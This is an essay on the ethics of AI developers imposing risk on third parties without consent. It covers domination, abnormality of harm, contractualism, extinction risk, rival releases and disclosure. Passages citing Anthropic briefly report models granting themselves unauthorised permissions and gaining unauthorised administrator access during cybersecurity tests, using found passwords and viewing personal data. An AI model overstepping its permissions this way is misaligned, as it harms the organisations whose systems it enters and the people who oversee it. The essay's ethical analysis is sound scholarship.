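Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, begin with a 2018 dispute in Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested in their neighbourhood and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family had a complaint about power even though the car missed the boy.

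The idea that exposing people to risk can dominate them comes from republican political philosophy, which understands freedom as not being subject to anyone's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master may be able to do as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Power is unchecked, or arbitrary, when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Putting people at risk dominates them when it makes their safety depend on such power, and the domination is worse when they can't easily escape.

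This fits the hospital example quite well. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the patients can't avoid the risk. The size of the risk matters much less than on the other accounts, just as the slave isn't free merely because his master is unlikely to turn cruel. Publishing a system card also makes little difference. The patients would have a weaker complaint if they could contest the release or an independent body could block it, even if an outage were just as likely. Developers already face some checks, such as lawsuits and lost sales, and Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that domination comes in degrees.

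The account seems to condemn too much. Someone who plays frisbee in a park decides, without asking, to put other people at a slight risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is only one reason against playing, and that the benefits of frisbee outweigh it, while the benefits in Chandler did not. But elsewhere in the paper they say that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. If the benefits of frisbee count, a developer will ask why the benefits of its model don't count too.

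They also accept that the account doesn't extend naturally to babies, because the theory of domination they rely on concerns relations between adults. They suggest that imposing a risk may be wrong for different reasons in different cases. That may be right, but then a newborn in intensive care would need a different complaint against the developer than her mother would, although the outage threatens both in the same way.

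### How abnormal the harm would be

Smith keeps the right but changes how risk is measured. He asks how abnormal it would be for the action to cause the harm, as well as how probable. A harm is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the action itself. If the man with 100,000 revolvers kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. If a toaster fire kills the neighbour, people will ask about the wiring, what was lying near the toaster and why nobody put the fire out.

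More formally, he ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, starting from 0 for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the action causes it, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which somebody performs the action. It is 0 for roulette, however many revolvers there are, and high for toast. People have a right that others not act in ways that make the abnormality of harm to them fall below some threshold.

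This threshold may be as hard to set as one for probability, but spreading the risk over more people no longer avoids it. In any world where the chemical harms someone downstream, it harms a particular person. So if harm to somebody would be normal, harm to at least one particular person would be normal too, and if everyone downstream is in the same position, harm to each of them would be normal. If people downstream could swallow a dangerous dose through ordinary use of the water, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million people's rights.

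The view gives a strange result when Smith changes the example by adding a fence along the river and penalties for trespassing, adjusting the other details to keep the chance of harming somebody the same. A poisoning would now need a special explanation, such as how the victim got past the fence. If a poisoning would be abnormal enough, dumping the chemical in the river infringes no rights and is better than dumping it in the pond, even though it has a roughly 63% chance of harming someone. Many people would reject that conclusion. Smith answers that they should stop trying to derive their verdict from individual rights alone.

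On his view, how many rights the developer infringes in the hospital example depends on how the outage would come about, which we can't tell from the figures. The developer infringes 50 million rights if the 1 in 1,000 chance is like a bullet in one of a thousand chambers, but may infringe none if it is like a fault in a toaster.

Misuse seems similar to the fenced river case, because the harm requires somebody to break the law. But the trespasser by the river is also the victim, and Smith mentions the victim's own conduct as part of why the dumper wouldn't be fully responsible. A hospital patient on a ventilator has done nothing comparable. Criminals also attack hospitals fairly often, sometimes with the help of AI. Frequency isn't the same as normality in Smith's sense, but after dozens of such attacks, the next one would hardly be puzzling.

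Fifty deaths might still need explaining. When the Romanian hospitals lost their computers in 2024, nobody reported a death, so people would ask what went wrong this time. The answer might be a failed backup or an ambulance sent too far away. Smith also admits that the verdict can depend on how much detail the description of the action includes. "Releasing a model" sounds more innocent than "releasing a model to anyone who pays, after criminals have used the last one".

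### When the developer has named the harm

Suppose the system card states that the model could help criminals shut down a hospital. On Smith's view, this statement can count against the developer, which could hardly ask how an outage happened after publishing the explanation in advance. Smith tentatively suggests that normality matters because an abnormal harm comes partly from circumstances outside the agent's awareness and control, so the agent isn't fully responsible for it. This further weakens the developer's position, since it can't claim to have been unaware of a harm it named beforehand.

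But a harm can be foreseen and still be abnormal, in the sense that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A toaster may come with a fire warning, but a fire would still need explaining. Similarly, a developer's general statement that catastrophe is possible doesn't make catastrophe normal. Anthropic's report that it has seen models give themselves permissions nobody had granted them is more damaging, because it describes something models have actually done. If one of those models got into a hospital's network that way, the fact that it exceeded its permissions would need no special explanation.

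A system card could also help the developer by giving evidence that an attack would succeed only if several independent safeguards failed together. If so, the outage would be more abnormal and the patients' complaint weaker. The safeguards would have this effect even if the developer never published anything. For the same reason, a developer can't make a harm more abnormal by keeping quiet about it.

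### Accidents and aggression

Many libertarians hold the non-aggression principle, which says that nobody may initiate force against other people or their property, and they have argued over whether imposing a risk violates it. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Murray Rothbard argued that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" to count as aggression, because a government that could act on vague future threats could excuse any tyranny. On that view, the man with the revolver is an aggressor but the ordinary driver isn't. Walter Block has argued that the risk of a plane crashing into someone's house doesn't violate the principle, and he considers the risks of nuclear power legitimate too.

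Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, objects that the non-aggression principle is all-or-nothing about risk and sets no threshold at which risk becomes aggression. One reply is that pointing a pistol at someone is a threat, whereas a risk of accidental damage isn't, and that people worried about planes can move.

By this standard, the developer in the hospital example hasn't aggressed against anybody. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the criminal is the aggressor, and if the model breaks in unprompted, it's an accident. The distinction gives the right answers about roulette and ordinary driving. But a drunk driver who swerves past a pedestrian isn't threatening anyone, and few people would say the pedestrian has a complaint only if the car hits them. A patient on a ventilator also can't follow the advice to move house. And if a theory permits a company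 to run a serious risk of killing everyone, as long as it would be an accident, that seems a better reason to doubt the theory than to accept the risk.

### Where the verdicts differ

Three changes to the hospital example show the disagreements. Each column covers one change, and everything else stays the same, including the 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage.

| Account | The outage threatens 100 million people and still kills 50 | An independent body can block the release | The outage would require several unusual failures |
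|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | Even further below the threshold | No difference | No difference |
| McCarthy | Twice as many infringements, each with half the risk | No difference | No difference |
| Oberdiek | Each person's options are slightly safer | No difference | No difference |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm | Same complaint, from twice as many people | Weaker complaint | No difference |
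| Smith | Same verdict, for twice as many people | No difference | Weaker complaint, or none |

The threshold is the most convenient account for a developer, but also the easiest to get around, by exposing more people or splitting one risky project into many. If it fails for that reason, third parties may well have a claim against a risk as small as one in a billion, as premise 1 assumes. But a developer might be able to answer that claim without getting consent from 50 million people. McCarthy would accept a strong enough reason for the release, Maheshwari and Nyholm would look for a check on the developer's power, and Smith would want safeguards that made the harm abnormal.

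## What could justify imposing a risk without consent

If the 50 million people in the hospital example have a claim against the developer that a good enough reason can outweigh, the developer needs to give such a reason. It will presumably say that its model is useful. Philosophers disagree about how useful the model would have to be and whether it matters who benefits.

### Adding up gains and losses

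Under the simplest method, the developer should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To put deaths and profits on the same scale, economists use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. This section assumes that figure.

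The release then costs

0.05 deaths × $10,000,000 = $500,000 a year,

or one cent for each of the 50 million people. If the model is worth a dollar a year to each of them, the benefit is $50 million, a hundred times the cost, and the developer should release it.

The sum is the same no matter who gets the $50 million, even if a million customers get $50 each and everyone else gets nothing. The size of each gain doesn't matter either, as long as enough people get one. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines killing a man, Bob, to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. If a life is valued at $10 million, the sum favours killing Bob as soon as each person would pay more than a dollar to avoid the discomfort. An economist would object that the figure is only meant for small risks to unidentified people, but it's not obvious why Bob should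 lose his protection if he is unidentified.

Then there is the question of whether to trust the 1 in 1,000. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer has badly misjudged its model and the true chance of an outage is 1 in 10. The overall probability is then

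0.99 × 1/1,000 + 0.01 × 1/10 ≈ 2/1,000,

and about half of it comes from the possible mistake. The release still passes easily at these stakes, but it wouldn't take many more doubts of this kind, or a much larger disaster, to change the answer.

### Each person's prospects beforehand

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism doesn't allow this kind of adding up. On his view, an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. As Endörfer explains, people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as what it would do to them, and they can't pool their complaints. It's also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Bob stands to lose his life and each of the others stands to lose a little comfort, so Bob's complaint prevails however many of them there are.

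That works when everyone knows who will die. When nobody does, contractualists have to decide whether to consider people's complaints beforehand (ex ante) or after the harm has happened (ex post).

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die. Frick would choose the second. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the reasoning for one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the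 second vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Afterwards, one could tell the parents of a child who died that the choice had been in that child's best interest.

In the hospital example, each person's complaint beforehand is worth one cent. If each of them also gains a dollar, the developer can tell everyone that the release was in their interest, and it passes the ex ante test.

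If only customers gain, the developer can't tell a patient on a ventilator that she benefits too. She is a cent worse off and gets nothing in return, so she has a complaint, but a very small one. Endörfer discusses a similar case in which passengers get all the benefits of air travel while the people under the flight paths run a small risk of being hit by debris. On the ex ante view, the flights are permissible because a passenger who had to give up flying would have a much stronger complaint than a person under the flight path. Likewise, the developer may release the model because a customer who would otherwise lose $50 has a complaint 5,000 times as large as the patient's.

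A stricter version of the test could require that nobody's prospects get worse, but the developer could satisfy it by sending every third party a cent. Endörfer objects to this kind of solution with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to falling debris. The risk was one in a million and it would take $500,000 to make up for the injury, so paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents is worth as much beforehand as promising to compensate the victims. On the ex ante view, Jeb couldn't reasonably object to getting only the 50 cents. Endörfer calls this callous, and it would seem callous too to offer the families of 50 dead patients nothing beyond the cent already paid.

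Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects more generally that the ex ante view "proves too little". People who don't know how things will turn out for them will mostly favour whatever gives them the best prospects. When the risks and benefits are evenly spread, that is roughly whatever produces the largest total net benefit. So contractualists who wanted an alternative to adding up benefits and harms across people end up with nearly the same answers.

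### When the developer could find out more

The one-cent figure also depends on treating all 50 million people alike. Suppose instead that all 50 deaths would be among 10,000 patients on ventilators. Each of them then faces a risk of

1/1,000 × 50/10,000 = 1/200,000 a year,

which is worth $50. A benefit of one dollar no longer covers it, although the expected number of deaths hasn't changed.

A patient on a ventilator is one of the 10,000 and also one of the 50 million, and we can't determine by arithmetic which group's figure applies to her. Burri (2022) argues that principles about imposing risks shouldn't refer to quantified individual risks, partly because the available estimates probably won't fit the particular situation. The developer might reply that anyone could end up on a ventilator, so people's prospects should be judged before they fall ill. That restores the one-cent figure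 only by ignoring something the developer knows about the patients now in hospital.

Rüger has an example that makes this problem worse. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He offers to shoot either at the ordinary box, which would kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which would leave those hostages disfigured but otherwise well, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If everyone can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that this person should be saved. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (about 9.62 against 9.52). The ex ante view then favours letting him kill whoever is in it. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

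It would be just as odd if a developer could make a release more acceptable by not finding out which patients it endangers. Frick partly answers this in a variant of the vaccine case, where he lets people rely on their ignorance when finding out more would be a greater burden than anyone could fairly expect them to bear. Finding out that ventilators need a working hospital takes little effort, so ignorance would be a weak excuse for the developer.

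Another answer, from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints only for objective chance and not for ignorance. If the model already has a flaw that will cause an outage, the patients' complaints would count in full, even though the developer thinks an outage is unlikely. But Rüger doubts that objective chances of this sort exist. Even if they do, a developer couldn't easily tell how much of its 1 in 1,000 estimate reflected chance and how much reflected its own ignorance.

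### Looking back from the outage

Scanlon originally took the ex post view. In a passage Fried quotes, he considers a principle that a self-interested person might choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. He says the people who do worst under it could still reasonably reject it if they do extremely badly and nobody would do nearly as badly under some alternative.

On this test, the patient's complaint in the hospital example is that she died. The strongest complaint on the other side is that somebody went without a dollar, or without $50, so the release fails the test. It would fail with one death or with 50, because different people's complaints aren't added together. Fried quotes the philosopher James Lenman's summary of this kind of contractualism, that harm to you "cannot be straightforwardly compensated by benefits to me".

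Almost everything else also fails under the ex post view. Fried says that the view "proves too much", because any principle that allows a risk of grave harm would be unacceptable to a person who knew she would be the one to suffer it. Nobody would agree to die so that other people could have a new bridge or avoid chicken pox. This is the paralysis problem again, and air travel would have to stop because of Jeb. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

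Endörfer defends the ex post view by limiting it to foreseeable harms, meaning those where it's nearly certain that at least one person will suffer them. An outage with a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't foreseeable in this sense, so a contractualist might discount the patients' complaints after all. That helps a developer with one model for one year. But contractualists assess general principles, and a principle that permits this release also permits others like it. With 100 such models running for 30 years, and independent risks, the chance of at least one outage is

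1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 95%,

so the deaths become foreseeable and the complaints count in full again. Endörfer thinks that compensation can still make a risky practice acceptable if it makes up for enough of the harm. For Jeb that might be possible. It's much harder to see what would make up for a patient's death.

The ex ante test therefore seems too easy for a developer to pass, and the ex post test seems too hard for anyone to pass. I don't think we can decide by arithmetic which to use. In the customers-only case, the patient runs a risk entirely for other people's benefit, which seems to matter, and neither test accounts for it.

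### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads.

A release that benefits only customers fails Hansson's rule, however small the risk, because the rule requires that the patient herself benefit overall. On the ex ante test, by contrast, customers' gains could make up for her one-cent loss.

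If everyone gains a dollar, the patient is better off, but the system might still be inequitable. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish the people who decide about a risk from those who benefit from it and those who bear it. Most drivers belong to all three groups. In the hospital example, the developer decides, and the patients bear the risk without any say. If the developer and its customers also keep nearly all of the benefit, a dollar seems too little to be the patient's fair share.

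The rule is vague about how large a "system" is. If air travel is a system by itself, Jeb gets nothing from it and the planes have to stop. If the system is modern technology as a whole, it includes the ambulance that takes Jeb to hospital, and the planes can keep flying. But then a developer can defend almost any release by pointing out that patients benefit from technology too.

A reasonable compromise would be to count only benefits that people couldn't get without the risk. If AI helps researchers find new drugs, that is a reason to give it to those researchers, but not much of a reason to sell a model with hacking abilities to anyone who pays. Endörfer quotes a similar condition from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who thinks people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. A developer that could have tested its model for another month, or released it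 first to hospitals and security firms, would have trouble meeting this condition even if every patient gained a dollar.

### When everyone is at risk

The ex ante test is much more demanding when the disaster is extinction, because each person's risk of dying equals the chance of the disaster. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs each person $10, and a 2% chance costs each person $200,000. The true cost is probably higher, since people demand far more money per unit of risk when the risk is large.

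Häggström's taxi passengers refused a 1% risk of death to save five minutes, but he doesn't demand zero risk. He would accept a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, because crossing the street might be more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. The limit on acceptable risk must therefore be somewhere above 1 in 10³⁰. He doesn't say exactly how large the benefits would have to be to justify a one-in-a-million risk, which would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

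In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that it "might be as high as 0.02". He separately estimated a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would help save humanity. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

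A 2% risk of killing all eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson may be willing to accept that risk to his own life, but other people could want the answers less or not think they are worth dying for. Häggström won't give a figure for acceptable risk, but says it is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Others would dispute that estimate, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy.

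Aaronson was also talking about a single bargain, and Häggström warns against applying his 2% separately to each new model. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe after n releases is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35. At 1% per release, it would take 69 releases for the chance to exceed 50%, and at 10% it would take seven.

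The risks of the 35 releases might not be independent. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a training method shared by all the models works, all 35 could carry little more risk than one. But later models will probably be more capable, which could make each release riskier than the last. A limit on the combined risk of all releases, like the limits some regulators set on public risk, would at least stop each developer from claiming the full 2%.

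Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* agrees with Aaronson that a world where nobody tries to create AI would be depressing, but argues that bets on everyone's survival should be treated differently. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going badly, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in abundance. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that anybody survives is 1 in 1,024.

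### The cost of waiting

Developers can reply that holding the model back also harms people who, like the patients put at risk by its release, didn't consent to the decision. People die of diseases that AI might help cure, and criminals attack hospitals that AI might help defend.

Suppose the model in the hospital example would also prevent 0.2 expected deaths a year among the same 50 million people, by finding flaws in hospital software and speeding up medical research. Releasing it would then save a net 0.15 lives a year and lower each person's annual chance of dying by three in a billion. The release passes the ex ante test even if the patients receive no money. The ex post test no longer clearly forbids it, because someone who dies because the model wasn't released has as strong a complaint as someone who dies in the outage. This is the strongest case a developer can make for release,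 provided the estimate of 0.2 is accurate.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the argument on a much larger scale. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, the condition being ordinary human mortality. A simplified calculation shows how this can justify enormous risks. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 400. If failure kills her at once, the gamble breaks even when

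(1 − p) × 400 = 40,

which gives p = 90%. Bostrom's models are more elaborate and include progress in safety and the quality of people's lives, but he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* takes a person-affecting stance, meaning it counts only what happens to people who already exist. Anyone who cares about future generations has much more to lose. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that this stance is the correct one, and a critic complains that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the position abhorrent under present circumstances.

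The surgery comparison raises the problem of consent again, because a patient can decline risky surgery. In the simplified calculation, someone with five years left to live should accept a risk of up to nearly 99%, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 85%. An old man could therefore rationally take a risk that his granddaughter would refuse, even though a bad outcome would kill them both.

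According to the abstract of Bostrom's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy under many settings of his model is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His argument therefore doesn't support releasing an AI system as soon as it's ready, and a developer who cites the harms of delay would still have to explain why they skipped the pause.

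Causing harm is also different from failing to prevent it. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients who will otherwise die. A developer that holds back its model fails to prevent some deaths from disease, but it didn't cause the disease. If it releases the model and patients die because the model shuts down a hospital by itself, the developer has helped cause their deaths. If a criminal uses the model to kill people, the developer has contributed less directly, by supplying the tool.

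This difference shouldn't decide everything. If a release would save a million people and endanger one, it would be strange to withhold it just so that the developer endangers no one. But the difference does mean that a release may not be justified if it saves only slightly more people than it kills. And if a developer's duty to prevent deaths is so strong that it may endanger strangers to do so, it presumably also has a duty to give hospitals the model for free, which few developers would accept.

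### If rivals would release anyway

Developers can also argue that holding back wouldn't protect anyone. A deployment's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist without it, given that rival systems are available. If criminals could attack the same hospital with a rival's model, the marginal risk may be close to zero. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 reflects this reasoning, since the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

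The strongest form of the argument is that a careful developer makes the world safer by competing, because customers would otherwise buy from someone with worse safeguards. This is quite plausible for accidents, since a hospital that switches to a more reliable model is less likely to have an accident. It's less plausible for misuse, because a criminal can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and adding a safer model doesn't remove the others.

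The argument also fails when everyone uses it. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and a criminal could cause the outage with any one of them. Each developer expects the other nine to release, so each correctly calculates that its own release adds no risk. All ten release, and together they create the full 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage. That risk would not exist if they had all held back. Each soldier in a firing squad could reason the same way, since the prisoner will die even if that soldier doesn't shoot.

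Contractualists can avoid this problem because they ask which general principle people could reasonably reject. A patient can compare a rule that lets developers release whatever their rivals would release with a rule that requires all developers to hold back. The risk at stake for her is then the full 1 in 1,000, and no developer can subtract its rivals' share.

Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons AI companies go ahead despite the dangers, but he denies that an explanation is automatically an excuse. He thinks this reasoning, combined with commercial incentives, amounts to anti-social behaviour, like always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He also says that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of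 distrust of OpenAI. Each founder may have had good reasons to think their own company would be more responsible, but the result was four companies racing instead of one.

The argument is much stronger when a rival has already released an equally dangerous model as downloadable weights. Nobody can recall those weights, so a developer that then withholds a similar model may protect hardly anyone. A prediction that rivals will release soon is weaker evidence, particularly from a company that profits if people believe it. The company's own release can also make the prediction come true. Aaronson reports that his friends accused OpenAI of teaming up with Microsoft to bait Google into a race. If they were right, the risk from the models Google rushed out should count toward the marginal risk of OpenAI's models.

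## What disclosure does for people who cannot opt out

Publishing a risk doesn't improve a developer's reasons for imposing it. If the model in the hospital example would prevent more deaths than it causes, that is true whether or not anyone reads the system card. Premise 2 instead treats publication as a substitute for the consent that 50 million people can't give one by one. Whether it can be a substitute depends on what those people can do with the information.

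A warning can help people in four ways. They can avoid the risk, like a swimmer who hears about a sewage spill and stays out of the sea. They can prepare for it, like a family on a flood plain who keep sandbags. They can contest it by complaining, campaigning or voting. And if the harm happens, they can hold somebody to account, since a company that disclosed a danger in writing can't easily claim it didn't know about it.

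Patients in the hospital example can't avoid the risk and can do little to prepare for it, although their hospital can keep backups and practise with paper records. Anyone can contest the release, but that only helps if somebody with the power to stop or change it has to listen. After an outage, the families of patients who died could use the system card as evidence in court. This would come too late for the patients, but it has some value to the families, and the prospect of it might make the developer more careful beforehand.

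### A warning without a choice

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon discusses city officials who have to move hazardous waste. They fence off the site and warn residents to stay away. One resident hears the warning, goes to have a look anyway and gets hurt. Scanlon thinks she has no complaint against the officials, whether or not she agreed to the risk, because they gave her a good opportunity to protect herself.

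If the wind instead blew the dust into every house in the city, so that staying indoors didn't help, the same warning wouldn't answer the residents' complaint, because it would no longer give them a choice. A patient on a ventilator who reads a system card is in roughly the same position, because they can't avoid the risks it describes.

A developer could rightly reply that secrecy would be worse, since patients could then also complain that the company hid the danger from them. Disclosure prevents that complaint, but the company still has to answer the one about the outage.

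### Factories and water companies

A more promising defence of disclosure is that it would protect people who can't protect themselves, because companies behave better when they have to publish what they do. The best-known test is the US Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed a law in 1986 that makes factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures plant by plant. People who live next to a factory can't easily avoid its fumes, and the law didn't limit releases, but reported releases still fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

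Investors seem to have been part of the reason. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the EPA first released the data. Konar and Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. House buyers apparently cared less. Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (2003), found that the figures had virtually no effect on house prices in Massachusetts.

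It is unclear how much of the fall the inventory caused. Factories across the country had to start reporting at the same time, so there is no good comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA was separately asking companies to make voluntary cuts. Plants don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold looks as if it has stopped polluting. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, a reported fall of 45% could be a real fall of as little as 27%.

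The factories report their own figures and often estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reports on 12 air pollutants with EPA monitor readings and found that the readings didn't always show the large drops companies reported.

The evidence from tap water is cleaner. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail the report, while smaller ones may be able to share it less directly, such as by printing it in a newspaper. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing rule cut larger suppliers' total violations of drinking-water standards by 30%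 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

Households can buy bottled water but usually can't switch water companies, so the threat of losing customers probably doesn't explain much of this. More likely, managers didn't want to send thousands of people a letter admitting that they had broken the rules. If so, disclosure can help people who can't opt out. But limits were already in place, and a supplier that exceeded one had to report a violation, so customers didn't need to know any chemistry to be angry about it.

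### When a warning makes things worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from other students who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and they suggested about $16.50 on average. Others earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 if the guesser did.

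The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they made worse guesses than those who didn't know. One explanation is that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Another is that advisers felt entitled to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

An experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in jars is weak evidence that a frank system card makes a developer reckless. But the argument from disclosure could encourage the same reasoning in a company, that having warned everybody, it is free to go ahead. Disclosure at least let the students subtract a few dollars from the estimate they heard, whereas a patient on a ventilator can't use a warning to reduce the harm from an outage.

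In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure mostly fails even when people have a choice. They say it works only if lawmakers identify the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people don't read it, which is reasonable given how many mortgage papers, privacy policies and medical forms they would have to get through. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway because it costs the government little and hardly anyone opposes it, so they can pass a disclosure rule instead of a more effective one.

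They mainly criticize disclosure meant to help ordinary people choose, and third parties to an AI deployment aren't choosing anything. Bennear and Olmstead's result also suggests that a report can work even if few people read it carefully, as long as the company worries about those who do. But the point about lawmakers applies fully to AI. If a government accepts a system card as an answer to the public's complaint, it has less reason to look for a better answer.

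AI companies' disclosures would need to copy certain features of the successful examples. Every factory reports in the same unit, pounds, so journalists can rank the factories. Residents can look up a plant near their home. Water suppliers have to say whether they broke a legal limit.

### Ninety-three pages for investors

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 comes from a much older disclosure system. Its risk factors fill 93 pages, or 28% of the document. SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 50,400 in the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's and 15,600 in Meta's. Reading Anthropic's section at 250 words a minute would take more than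 four and a half hours.

Reading a company's risk disclosures could be useful to an investor. A market strategist told Mint that companies have to set out their risks clearly "so that people understand if they want to participate". Investors who dislike what they read can buy something else, so this is the one case where disclosure comes close to securing consent, though only to the loss of their own money.

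A third party who read the risk factors, such as a hospital's head of security, would learn some things they could use. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to NDTV Profit, the company also told investors that its safeguards may be out of date or accidentally switched off, and that how well it checks customers' identities depends on how they get access.

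But a passage that Mint quotes supports Chakravorti's complaint that the prospectus treats harm to other people as a cost to the company. In it, Anthropic lists the consequences of a major safety incident caused by anyone's AI as reputational damage to the industry, public backlash and regulation that could hurt its business. Companies are required to describe risks to their business in a prospectus, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for doing so.

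The length is also less informative than it looks. CBS News cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that companies going public commonly include a long list of risks. Doing so protects them, because investors will find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. thezvi, who read the filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate and complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger quite a lot. The warnings that Nolan quotes describe what "could" or "may" happen without giving a probability, so she cites the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who took that estimate seriously would presumably want to know whether the company agrees with it.

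Investors may not punish AI companies for risk as they punished polluters in 1989. When the filing came out, CBS News reported that Anthropic's value was expected to top $1 trillion. The investors Hamilton studied were reacting to news about pollution that might cost the firms money, but an AI company's most dangerous abilities may also be its most profitable.

### A second statement, for everyone else

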